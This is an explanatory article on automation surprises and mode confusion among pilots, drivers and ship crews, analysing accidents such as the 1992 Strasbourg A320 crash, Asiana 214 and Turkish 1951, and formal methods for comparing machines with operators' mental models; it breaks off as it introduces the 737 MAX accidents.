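# Automation surprises and mode confusion in operators of complex automated systems

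## What an operator of an automated system has to predict

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have collected cases since the 1980s, mostly from airliners, where computers fly much of the route. The subject also matters in air defense, where American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

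Earl Wiener, a psychologist who spent years studying airline crews, liked to say that pilots on a highly automated flight deck most often ask what the automation is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, gave a longer list, and parts of it are closer to complaints. Pilots wanted the machine to stop interrupting them while they were busy, and they knew there was some way to get it to do what they wanted but could not find it.

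These pilots are doing supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches an automated system and steps in when needed. A driver using cruise control does the same on a small scale, and cruise control is simple enough to describe completely. Andre and Degani (1997) did so in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* after the cruise control nearly caused an accident.

Degani was driving on a highway one rainy night in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. He switched the cruise control on, pressed the set-speed button, and the car held 40. Later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and the car had no indicator to show that it was on. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill and round a curve into a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal to let the car coast. When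 the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again, the car jolted, and he lost control of it as it entered the intersection, where there were no other cars at the time.

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input. The cruise control has five relevant states, and the result of lifting a foot from the gas pedal depends on which one it is in.

| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | Result when the driver's foot is off the gas pedal |
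|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car slows |
| On, no speed set | Driver | The car slows |
| On, speed stored, after the driver has braked | Driver | The car slows, unless the driver presses "resume" |
| Engaged, with the driver overriding it | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then holds it |
| Engaged and active | Cruise control | The car holds the set speed |

Andre and Degani wrote that to anticipate what such a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its states and of the changes between them, has to sense the events that trigger those changes, and has to keep track of the current state. Human-factors researchers call the first of these a mental model, meaning the beliefs about how a system works that an operator uses to predict its behavior. Once Degani had forgotten setting the speed, even a perfect mental model would not have let him predict which of two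 outcomes would follow, because the switches and buttons looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged and overridden. Airliners do better on this point because their displays include mode annunciations, which show the active modes and the armed modes, which are set to take over once some condition is met.

### Surprise, mode error and mode confusion

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active or what the active mode does. Degani's confusion began somewhere in the ten miles he drove at 60 miles per hour. It did no harm then, because the gas pedal works the same way whether the cruise control is off or overridden. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the active mode. Degani made one when he lifted his foot and counted on the car to keep slowing. The automation surprise came last,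 at 40 miles per hour, when the cruise control went from overridden to active. This was an uncommanded mode change, the only change of state in the device that did not result immediately from something the driver did.

The sequence can stop early. If the driver had touched the brake at 45, the cruise control would have disengaged, the car would have kept slowing, and he would never have learned that he had been wrong about the cruise control for ten miles. Norman (1981) explained in *Categorization of Action Slips* that people detect a slip only by comparing what happened with what they expected, and that nothing prompts the comparison if no difference shows. Some of the slips in his collection were discovered long afterwards, and he noted that others never are.

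Operators can also be surprised without having made a mode error. *Models of Automation Surprise*, a 2017 survey of 200 airline pilots, quotes one who said that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back toward the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why it did this and was still surprised for a fraction of a second. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a fatal accident in which equipment failed and no one had mistaken one mode for another. A propeller aircraft leaving Los Angeles had a device that senses a loss of engine power and feathers that engine's propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although the engine was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft,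 and came down in the Pacific.

Researchers have not always distinguished automation surprises from mode confusion. Andre and Degani used "automation surprises" for the errors and problems that follow when an operator loses track of modes, and complained that the phrase was ill-defined. Woods and Sarter used it for any situation in which the automation's action or inaction surprises the crew, and counted mode errors as one of several possible triggers. The wider definition fits the cases better because it includes the broken hose and the pilot who understood the system but was still surprised.

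### Over-trust, inattention and startle

Mode confusion is easy to conflate with several other problems that appear in the same accident reports. One is over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Degani had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, so his trouble was hardly that he trusted it too much.

Researchers disagree about whether over-trust nonetheless causes most surprises. In a model by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, trust grows while nothing contradicts it, and the operator pays less attention to the instruments and loses track of the situation. A single contradiction may then reduce trust sharply. In a rival model by Amy Rankin and colleagues, operators try to make sense of the situation by fitting what they see into their current understanding, until the mismatch grows too large to ignore. *Models of Automation Surprise* compares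 the two. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 reported no change in their trust afterwards. Too much trust or complacency was named as a cause in 38 cases, even though pilots could name as many causes as they liked. These answers favor the second model, but less strongly than they appear to, because they rely on memory and pilots may be reluctant to recognize or report their own complacency.

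An operator who understands every mode of a system can still suffer mode confusion by not watching it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they dealt with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot disengaged while they were busy with the bulb, and Wiener and Curry record that they missed both the slow descent and the chime that warned of it. Because no one was checking, the crew went on believing that the autopilot was holding their altitude, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Better training on autopilot modes would probably not have helped them much.

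Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), distinguish it from surprise, which they define as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. A loud noise can startle someone who expected it, and a slow drift off course can surprise a pilot without startling them. When they gave 20 airline pilots an unexpected stall in a simulator, measures of surprise rose more than measures of startle. Degani was very likely startled and surprised at the same time.

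### Written rules and learned behavior

Cruise control like Degani's is a rule-based system, which means its responses follow conditions that its designers wrote. The table above holds most of the logic a driver needs, and a patient driver could memorize it. A learned system has a component whose responses engineers fitted to data or a training program found by trial and error. For example, to build a camera unit that detects vehicles on the road ahead, engineers collect many pictures that people have labeled and run a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers don't write down what a truck looks like. In trial-and-error training, the program tries out actions, often in a simulation, and a score makes the successful ones more likely next time. Both methods produce a large set of numbers with no list of conditions for a driver to study,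 which is one reason learned systems are harder to predict.

Most systems with a learned component also have written rules. A car that keeps its distance from traffic may use a learned component to find the vehicle ahead and a written rule to set its own speed. The driver has to predict whether the camera will pick out a particular truck in the current light and from the current angle, and what the rule will do once the truck is detected. The autopilots of the 1980s and early 1990s had only written rules, so the classic studies are about trained professionals failing to predict behavior that somebody had written down.

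### How the idea developed

The term "mode error" comes from text editors. Early editing programs had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and people kept typing in the wrong one. Norman reported that in one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the means of undoing the deletion. He had gone through roughly 1,000 incidents of people doing things they had not meant to do, about 200 of them from his own collection. He classed mode errors as misreadings of the situation, in which a person forms a sensible intention and carries it out correctly but is mistaken about the circumstances. He already listed aircraft autopilots and digital watches among the devices on which people are likely to make such errors.

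The aviation researchers Wiener and Curry questioned the hope that automation would remove human error from the cockpit. They pointed out that when a machine takes over a control task, the pilot becomes a monitor and supervisor, a role that brings its own errors. They also asked whether an automatic system should change its configuration and then inform the pilot, or wait for the pilot to agree first. They cited a pilot who had watched an aircraft in navigation mode turn the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed immediately, but the aircraft turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted.

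Curry (1985), in *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, followed the arrival of the Boeing 767 at three airlines. Most pilots enjoyed flying it and chose to use the new equipment. They named the interaction between the autopilot and automatic throttle as the main source of confusion or surprise. Several had disconnected the throttle system and later found it working again; one thought it was easy to reconnect it unknowingly by selecting a speed mode. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews for three years and found that they were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed views on how automation affected workload and errors. Wiener expected the findings to apply to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing as well. Slides for a talk, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, list the downing of Iran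 Air flight 655 by the warship USS Vincennes among the relevant accidents.

Bainbridge, writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, explained that the supervisor's job is awkward because designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not think how to automate. The person who must take over in an emergency has had little practice and has lost touch with the current state of the plant. On Bainbridge's account, experienced operators carry in their heads predictions and decisions they have already worked out from the readings. These take time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. If a computer is faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look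 acceptable.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods brought the two lines of research together. Norman's text editors did nothing until the user acted, so losing track of the mode did no harm before then. Sarter and Woods saw that this was no longer true in a modern cockpit. A flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner from takeoff to landing, may change mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. A pilot can then go wrong by failing to intervene. With Charles Billings they wrote a handbook chapter on the subject, *Automation surprises* (1997). A year later Woods and Sarter concluded that the risk is greatest when a system acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. After crashes,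 designers had often told them that the system had performed as designed. Woods and Sarter objected to blaming either careless pilots or too much automation, and treated the surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crew and machine.

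## When the same control does different things: mode errors

On January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot was taking the aircraft down at a steady 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the correct rate. The same dial set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The leading explanation is that the crew entered "33" for the 3.3-degree descent the captain had briefed, while the dial was in the mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

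An angle and a vertical speed can describe the same descent, and ground speed links the two. One knot is about 101 feet per minute, so an aircraft moving at 145 knots over the ground, a reasonable speed for an airliner on approach, covers about 14,680 feet each minute. On a 3.3-degree path it loses

14,680 × tan 3.3° ≈ 14,680 × 0.0577 ≈ 850 feet per minute.

The Air Inter flight was moving faster, at about 170 knots. At that speed, the same path requires a descent of about 990 feet per minute, while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute gives a path of nearly 11 degrees, roughly the angle at which the aircraft hit the mountain.

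### The descent into Strasbourg

The captain had planned a different approach but gave it up late to avoid a delay. A controller then gave him headings that would bring the aircraft back to the start of the final descent, and he followed them using the autopilot's heading mode. The A320's autopilot paired heading with vertical speed, and track (the direction of travel over the ground) with flight path angle. A single button switched between the two pairs. Because the captain stayed in heading mode to follow the controller, the descent dial would control vertical speed when he used it several minutes later.

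Under Air Inter's procedures, crews were to switch to track and flight path angle mode before the final turn. The commission of investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993) suggests that the captain may have delayed the switch because heading mode made the controller's instructions easier to follow. About four minutes before the descent, he had worked out the angle and announced it to the copilot. He still had to press the mode button, turn the dial to that number and pull the dial to start the descent.

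The panel did little to prevent errors in the first of those steps. The mode button was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the dial, and an identical button beside the dial switched the altitude display to meters. Each click of the dial was worth 0.1 degrees in one mode and 100 feet per minute in the other, so entering either value took the same movement, slightly more than one full turn. The window showed "-3.3" in the first mode and "-33" in the second, with the mode's name in letters about a third the size of the digits.

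The aircraft's first movements did not reveal the mistake either. The autopilot limited how sharply it lowered the nose, and extending the flaps had just put the aircraft into a slight climb. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission calculated that in these conditions a descent would begin the same way whether the pilot had ordered 1,050 or 6,000 feet per minute, and that only the time the aircraft spent accelerating downward would differ.

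The descent took just under a minute. The aircraft had turned too tightly to line up with the runway, and both pilots were concentrating on that. The vertical speed display turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later the captain noticed the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. He then said something quietly about watching the descent, just as the copilot was reporting their progress toward the approach path, but neither pilot tried to pull up.

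Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and it was the first airliner to have a flight path angle mode. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. In a simulation, the first useful alarm came 18 seconds before impact. Such alarms had alerted the crews in two similar incidents, but the commission thought this crew's reaction would have depended heavily on how the airline had trained them to treat alarms.

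### How certain the inquiry was

Fire destroyed the flight data recorder's tape. A second recorder, intended for maintenance, survived, but it did not store the selected vertical mode, so the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators had to infer the mode from the way the aircraft moved. In vertical speed mode, under the conditions of this flight, the autopilot would begin to ease out of its nose-down movement when the descent rate was 1,050 feet per minute short of its target. The recording shows the jolt that marks this change at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matches a target of 3,300. In flight path angle mode, even with the dial at its maximum of 9.9 degrees, the jolt would have come at about 1,965 feet per minute and the descent rate would have settled at about 3,050. The commission concluded, on strong evidence, that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed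 mode.

The commission wrote that it could not establish with any certainty why the autopilot had a target of 3,300. It rated two explanations "quite probable". One is that the captain believed he was in flight path angle mode, because he had forgotten to switch, had forgotten which modes were paired, or had pressed the identical button beside the dial. The other is that he knew he was in vertical speed mode and meant to stay there, but mechanically dialed the number from his briefing. The commission did not rule out a fault in the control panel, but considered it very improbable.

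The captain made a mode error in the strict sense only if he was wrong about the mode. If he knew he was in vertical speed mode when he dialed 33, his error was in the number he entered. This distinction tends to disappear in later accounts. *Airbus A320-111*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says the investigation considered a mistaken choice of mode "highly probable". But the commission gave that explanation no more weight than the possibility that the captain dialed the number mechanically.

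The number matched the briefed digits, which is good evidence that the captain dialed it deliberately. The commission considered whether he had spun the dial roughly, meaning to refine the setting afterwards, but objected that the digits would then have matched by chance. The same objection applies to a fault that corrupted the number on its way to the autopilot, but not to a dead mode button, which would have left a correctly dialed 33 in the wrong mode. From reported incidents, the commission estimated that A320 crews chose the wrong vertical mode and failed to notice for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. It estimated that the dialed number was corrupted about once in a million hours. The second estimate rests on a single faulty unit, so the tenfold difference is rough.

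The commission could not show that the panel's layout had caused the error, or that a different layout would have prevented it. But it did conclude that the layout made certain errors more likely when a crew was suddenly busy, and instructors had reported fairly frequent confusion of the two modes in training. These findings are compatible, because a design can raise the rate of an error across thousands of flights without anyone being able to prove that it caused a particular one.

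### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

Asaf Degani, the driver in the cruise control incident, later worked with the control theorist Michael Heymann on a way to find such traps in advance. They described it in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), using an airliner's autopilot as their main example.

They describe a machine by a set of states, a set of events and a transition rule. If the machine is in state *s* and event *e* occurs, the rule δ gives the next state:

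*s′* = δ(*s*, *e*).

The operator's mental model is a machine of the same kind, usually with fewer states. The simpler model is adequate if it still predicts every change the operator needs to know about. A driver, for example, can ignore most of what happens inside a gearbox.

To compare a machine with the operator's model of it, an analyst starts both in matching states, applies the same event to each, and records the resulting pair of states. The analyst then tries every event from every new pair until no new pairs appear. Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of problems among these pairs. In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the operator's model is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that the operator's model does not include. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make.

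As a small example, suppose the Strasbourg dial is already set to 33 and the crew can do three things: press the mode button, press the altitude-units button, or pull the dial to start the descent. The example ends once the descent has begun.

| State of the autopilot | Press the mode button | Press the altitude-units button | Pull the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, in vertical speed mode | Level, in flight path angle mode | No change of mode | Descending at 3,300 feet per minute |
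| Level, in flight path angle mode | Level, in vertical speed mode | No change of mode | Descending at 3.3 degrees |
| Descending at 3,300 feet per minute | End of example | End of example | End of example |
| Descending at 3.3 degrees | End of example | End of example | End of example |

In one of the commission's variants, the captain has mixed up the two buttons. His model matches the table, except that he believes the altitude-units button switches the mode and the mode button does not. The autopilot and the captain's model both start level, in vertical speed mode.

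| What the captain does | Autopilot | Captain's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Level, vertical speed | Level, vertical speed | No error, but both a blocking and an augmenting state |
| Presses the altitude-units button | Level, vertical speed | Level, flight path angle | Error state |
| Pulls the dial | Descending at 3,300 feet per minute | Descending at 3.3 degrees | Error state |

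At the start, the captain is right about the mode. The pair is a blocking state because the real mode button would switch the autopilot to flight path angle, a change missing from his model. It is also an augmenting state because he expects the other button to switch the mode, which it cannot do. When he presses that button, he believes the mode has changed, but the autopilot stays in the same mode. The mode confusion begins then, while the aircraft is still flying level as he expects. The mode error occurs when he pulls the dial.

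The autopilot's four states and the four states in the captain's mental model make 16 possible pairs. If the captain mixes up the buttons, eight of these pairs can occur, and four of the eight are error states. If the captain's model is correct, only four pairs can occur, and the two states match in each.

The opposite mistake is much less dangerous. A captain who wants to descend at 800 feet per minute, and believes he is in vertical speed mode, turns the dial to 8. In flight path angle mode, that setting commands a 0.8-degree descent, which at 145 knots is about 200 feet per minute. The aircraft stays too high to land but clear of the mountain.

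People can search an example of this size by hand, and computers can search larger systems using a technique called model checking. Either way, the comparison finds faults in what an operator has learned or can see, and some of the Strasbourg explanations involve neither. If the captain had a perfect model but forgot to press the mode button, his model and the autopilot would have received the same events and should have stayed in agreement. The lapse would have been in his memory of what he had done. The comparison would also miss the error if he had identified the mode correctly but still dialed the briefed number.

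Andre and Degani tried to deal with forgetting by setting a stricter test, which requires that an operator be able to tell the machine's current state from the display alone, without remembering earlier actions. The cruise control failed because its switches were uninformative. The Strasbourg panel passes because its window named the active mode. But the test ignores how large the label is and whether anyone is looking at it. A design that passes may therefore still mislead a busy crew, although failing the test does indicate a real defect.

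### Modes divided between people

Andre and Degani also described a familiar problem with a universal remote control. Someone watching a film presses "mute" and nothing happens. The button and the television both work, but the remote is set to control the video recorder. In 2017, a similar arrangement on the bridge of an American destroyer involved two consoles, with a different sailor at each.

*Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) presents the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the USS John S. McCain was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait with the helmsman controlling both the steering and the engines. The commanding officer saw that the helmsman was having trouble doing both and ordered the crew to move control of the engines to the neighboring console, the lee helm. The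 sailors unknowingly moved the steering there as well.

When the helmsman turned his wheel and the rudder did not respond, he reported that the ship had lost steering. The lee helm actually had control of the rudder, but he could not distinguish this from a broken rudder. The sailor at the lee helm could have steered the ship but did not know it. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the ship was in one state while everyone involved had a model that put it in another, so no one on the team could correct the others.

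The crew then mistook the mode of a second control. On this console, the throttles for the two propeller shafts could be linked, so that moving one moved both, or they could work separately. They were separate when the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left-hand shaft. The other shaft kept its speed and pushed the ship further into a left turn, across the tanker's path. The ships collided about three minutes after the report of lost steering, and ten sailors died.

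The crew was steering the ship in backup manual mode, which let one console take control without agreement from the other. The Safety Board listed this as a contributing factor. It found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate bridge procedures. Putting more weight on the organization than on the consoles is reasonable, since a well-drilled crew would have checked which station had control, but that check was necessary only because control could move so easily.

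A second operator can help check which mode a system is in, but can also change what the first operator's controls do. The Strasbourg pilots needed to know only which mode the dial was in, and either of them could have read it from the panel. On the destroyer, each sailor needed to know what the other console was doing, and one sailor's action could change what the other's controls did.

### Would fewer modes help?

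If every control did only one thing, nobody could make a mode error. Some software designers have made this a goal. In the 1970s, Larry Tesler helped build a text editor at Xerox in which typing always entered text, so users could not make the mode errors in Norman's examples.

Cockpits are harder to simplify, because pilots use the modes for different jobs. If Airbus had kept only vertical speed, as on older aircraft, pilots could not confuse it with flight path angle, but they would have more adjustments to make. To stay on a 3.3-degree path, they would have to set about 990 feet per minute at 170 knots, reduce it to about 850 as the aircraft slowed to 145, and correct it again if the wind changed. Flight path angle mode makes these adjustments automatically. Keeping only flight path angle would be no better, because controllers sometimes ask for a particular rate of climb or descent.

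Pilots can also make errors when they calculate a descent rate by hand, but probably not this one. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission found it highly improbable that the captain had meant to set a vertical speed and miscalculated it, because 3,300 feet per minute is so far from a normal approach that the pilots would have noticed. A pilot who works out a rate has some idea of what it should be, whereas at Strasbourg the digits were sensible and only their units were wrong.

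A designer could instead keep both functions and give each its own dial, but pilots would then sometimes reach for the wrong dial. In one account of the Strasbourg crash, the captain's difficulty began when he confused two buttons that each did one thing but looked alike. Separate controls help only if they look and feel different, and a cockpit has limited room for them.

Airlines can also reduce the number of modes in use by telling crews to avoid some of them. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, and that their crews did not use some features at all. This saves training time, but the unused modes remain in the aircraft, and a crew can still enter one by accident and will know little about it.

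Andre and Degani argued that adding functions can make a product less useful if people cannot tell its modes apart. They called for the device to show its mode clearly, but not for removing modes altogether. This seems the better position for equipment like an autopilot. Removing a mode makes the most sense when it saves little work. The destroyer's separate transfer of each control, which needed no agreement from the other console, is a more plausible candidate for removal than flight path angle.

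Most remedies have kept the modes and made them harder to confuse. According to the FAA, the A320's window gained two digits in vertical speed mode after the Strasbourg crash, so that it read "-3300". In 2019 the US Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, whose position a sailor can see and feel.

Another approach is to make a mode last only while the user holds down a control, as with the Shift key. Caps Lock stays on after the key is released, so people sometimes type a line of accidental capitals. Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton tested the idea in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992). People editing text made fewer mode errors when they kept a mode active by holding down a foot pedal than when only the screen showed the mode. The method suits short actions best, since a pilot cannot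 hold down a pedal for a whole descent.

The A320 already had some protection against mode errors. When a pilot switched modes, the autopilot replaced the old target with whatever the aircraft was doing at that moment, according to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism. Switching modes therefore could not turn a descent of 3.3 degrees into one of 3,300 feet per minute. This protected a crew that set the number before changing the mode, but not one that forgot to change the mode and then set the number.

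Designers could go further and have the autopilot reject a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute near the ground. Pilots would then also have to learn when the dial has no effect. The A320 had a similar limit for airspeed. If the aircraft exceeded the maximum speed for its flap setting by 4 knots, the autopilot would switch from the selected descent to another mode without crew input. At Strasbourg, the aircraft hit the mountain at 190 knots, below the 200-knot maximum for its flap setting.

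## Mode changes the operator did not command

At Strasbourg, the mode of the descent dial depended on whether a pilot had pressed a button. Autopilots also change modes without a command, which some researchers call indirect transitions. Most of these changes are deliberate features. For example, pilots climbing to 5,000 feet want the aircraft to level off there without another button press. Problems arise when a change happens at a time, or for a reason, that the pilots' mental model does not include.

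At least six kinds of events can trigger such a change.

| Trigger | Example | Mode change |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft nears a target value | An MD-88 climbs toward its assigned altitude | The autopilot goes from climbing to leveling off |
| A command has a side effect | A Boeing 777 pilot pulls the thrust levers to idle | The automatic throttle stops controlling speed |
| A sensor gives a false reading | A Boeing 737's altimeter shows -8 feet at 2,000 feet | The automatic throttle enters its landing mode |
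| Another crew member touches a control | A DC-9 pilot cleans the autopilot panel | The autopilot goes from holding altitude to climbing |
| The aircraft reaches a protection limit | An Airbus A300 comes close to a stall | The engines increase thrust |
| Something outside disturbs the aircraft | A Boeing 737 hits the wake of another aircraft | The autopilot stops steering to the assigned heading |

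Accidents are a poor guide to how common each trigger is. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, reviewed reports that airline crews sent to a US incident database in 2012 and found 234 that described a surprise. They identified the trigger in 213. The pilots' own actions triggered 140 of these surprises, including 73 in which the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. The autopilot or another aircraft system triggered about a quarter of the 213. Trippe and Mauro list only 10 of the 234 reports as unexpected mode changes, but this category excludes cases that affected the aircraft's path or speed. A mode change that took an aircraft off its altitude would count as an altitude deviation, so the true number is probably higher.

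### Nearing a target altitude

The NASA researcher Everett Palmer watched 22 airline crews fly two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators and described five cases in which the aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) analyzed one of these cases in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode determined whether the aircraft climbed at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. A separate setting, altitude capture, made the aircraft stop at the altitude in the window if it was armed. Close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically disarmed altitude capture and entered a third pitch mode, which leveled the aircraft off smoothly. If a pilot then selected one of the climbing modes, it replaced the leveling-off mode, and the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at that altitude.

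In Palmer's case, the captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed the capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the fixed-airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into a climbing mode. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet. The captain said "Oops, it didn't arm," and leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

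His explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and later disarmed. No one can read a display in a tenth of a second, so he had almost certainly decided to turn the wheel before the mode changed. A blank space then replaced the letters "ALT" on the display, and at 4,000 feet per minute he had roughly 15 seconds to notice this clue.

### A command with a side effect

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control.

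The pilot was an experienced captain but new to the 777, and the aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, he selected a mode called flight level change, in which the autopilot flies to the selected altitude. He had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD.

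In HOLD, the thrust levers stay where they are until a pilot moves them. That is reasonable while the autopilot is on, because in flight level change the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the aircraft had held 210 knots in this combination of modes earlier in the approach. Once the pilot disconnected the autopilot, no automatic system was controlling the speed. He told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working".

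At 500 feet the airspeed was at its target of 137 knots, but it was falling fast and the engines were still at idle. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

Another side effect could have prevented the crash. The 777 has two flight directors, which show steering guidance on the pilots' displays. If the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed. Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, notes that the crew did this but never had both off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots.

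The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes, and the system's complexity and its inadequate description by Boeing and Asiana as contributing factors. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up even in HOLD, and KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the behavior. Monitoring the airspeed would have prevented the crash, whatever the pilot believed about HOLD. But his false belief was not just an individual error, since other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings.

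### A false reading from a sensor

On February 25, 2009, the autothrottle left Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, flying too slowly near Amsterdam. The plane crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometers from the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. On this flight the left one, which the autothrottle used, read -8 feet and did not flag the reading as an error. The autothrottle's landing mode cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) lists four conditions required for this mode: the measured height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended past 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or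 moving to one.

The false reading satisfied the height condition, and the crew had already set the flaps to 15. The landing mode still could not engage while the autopilot held 2,000 feet, because the altitude condition was not met. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft toward the runway late, which left it above the normal descent path, so the crew selected vertical speed mode to descend to that path. This ended the altitude hold and met the last condition, and the autothrottle entered the landing mode and pulled the thrust levers to idle.

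The pilots wanted idle thrust at that moment because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, found that for 70 seconds the aircraft behaved as they would have expected. The display read "RETARD", which was also the label for an ordinary idle descent. The speed then fell below the selected 144 knots and kept falling, while the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path. A stall warning went off at 460 feet. One pilot pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle, still in landing mode, pulled them back. By the time the crew had switched it off and applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled.

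The crew knew that the altimeter was faulty, and the captain and the safety pilot both mentioned it. They were flying on the right-hand autopilot, which used the good altimeter, and Dekker argued that their manuals and training would have led them to think this was enough protection. The manuals did not mention that the autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was engaged. Boeing had warned in 2004 against using the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing when a radio altimeter was out of order, but only in a guide that crews consult before departure.

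The Dutch Safety Board named the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch as a cause of the stall, alongside the altimeter fault. Dekker objected that telling pilots to watch harder ignores decades of research and leaves a single faulty sensor able to cause the same chain of events. Crews had met the fault on the same aircraft on each of the two previous days, and crews on four later flights met something similar. All of them landed safely after disconnecting the autothrottle and, in most cases, one or both autopilots. The four later flights were all on the proper descent path with a stable approach, where idle thrust would look wrong, whereas on flight 1951 it looked right for more than a minute. Their safe landings are therefore weak evidence that the Turkish crew was unusually inattentive.

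On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading could activate a function that pilots had never heard of. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it so that the aircraft would handle like the previous 737, and left it out of the crew manual. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs what happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018.

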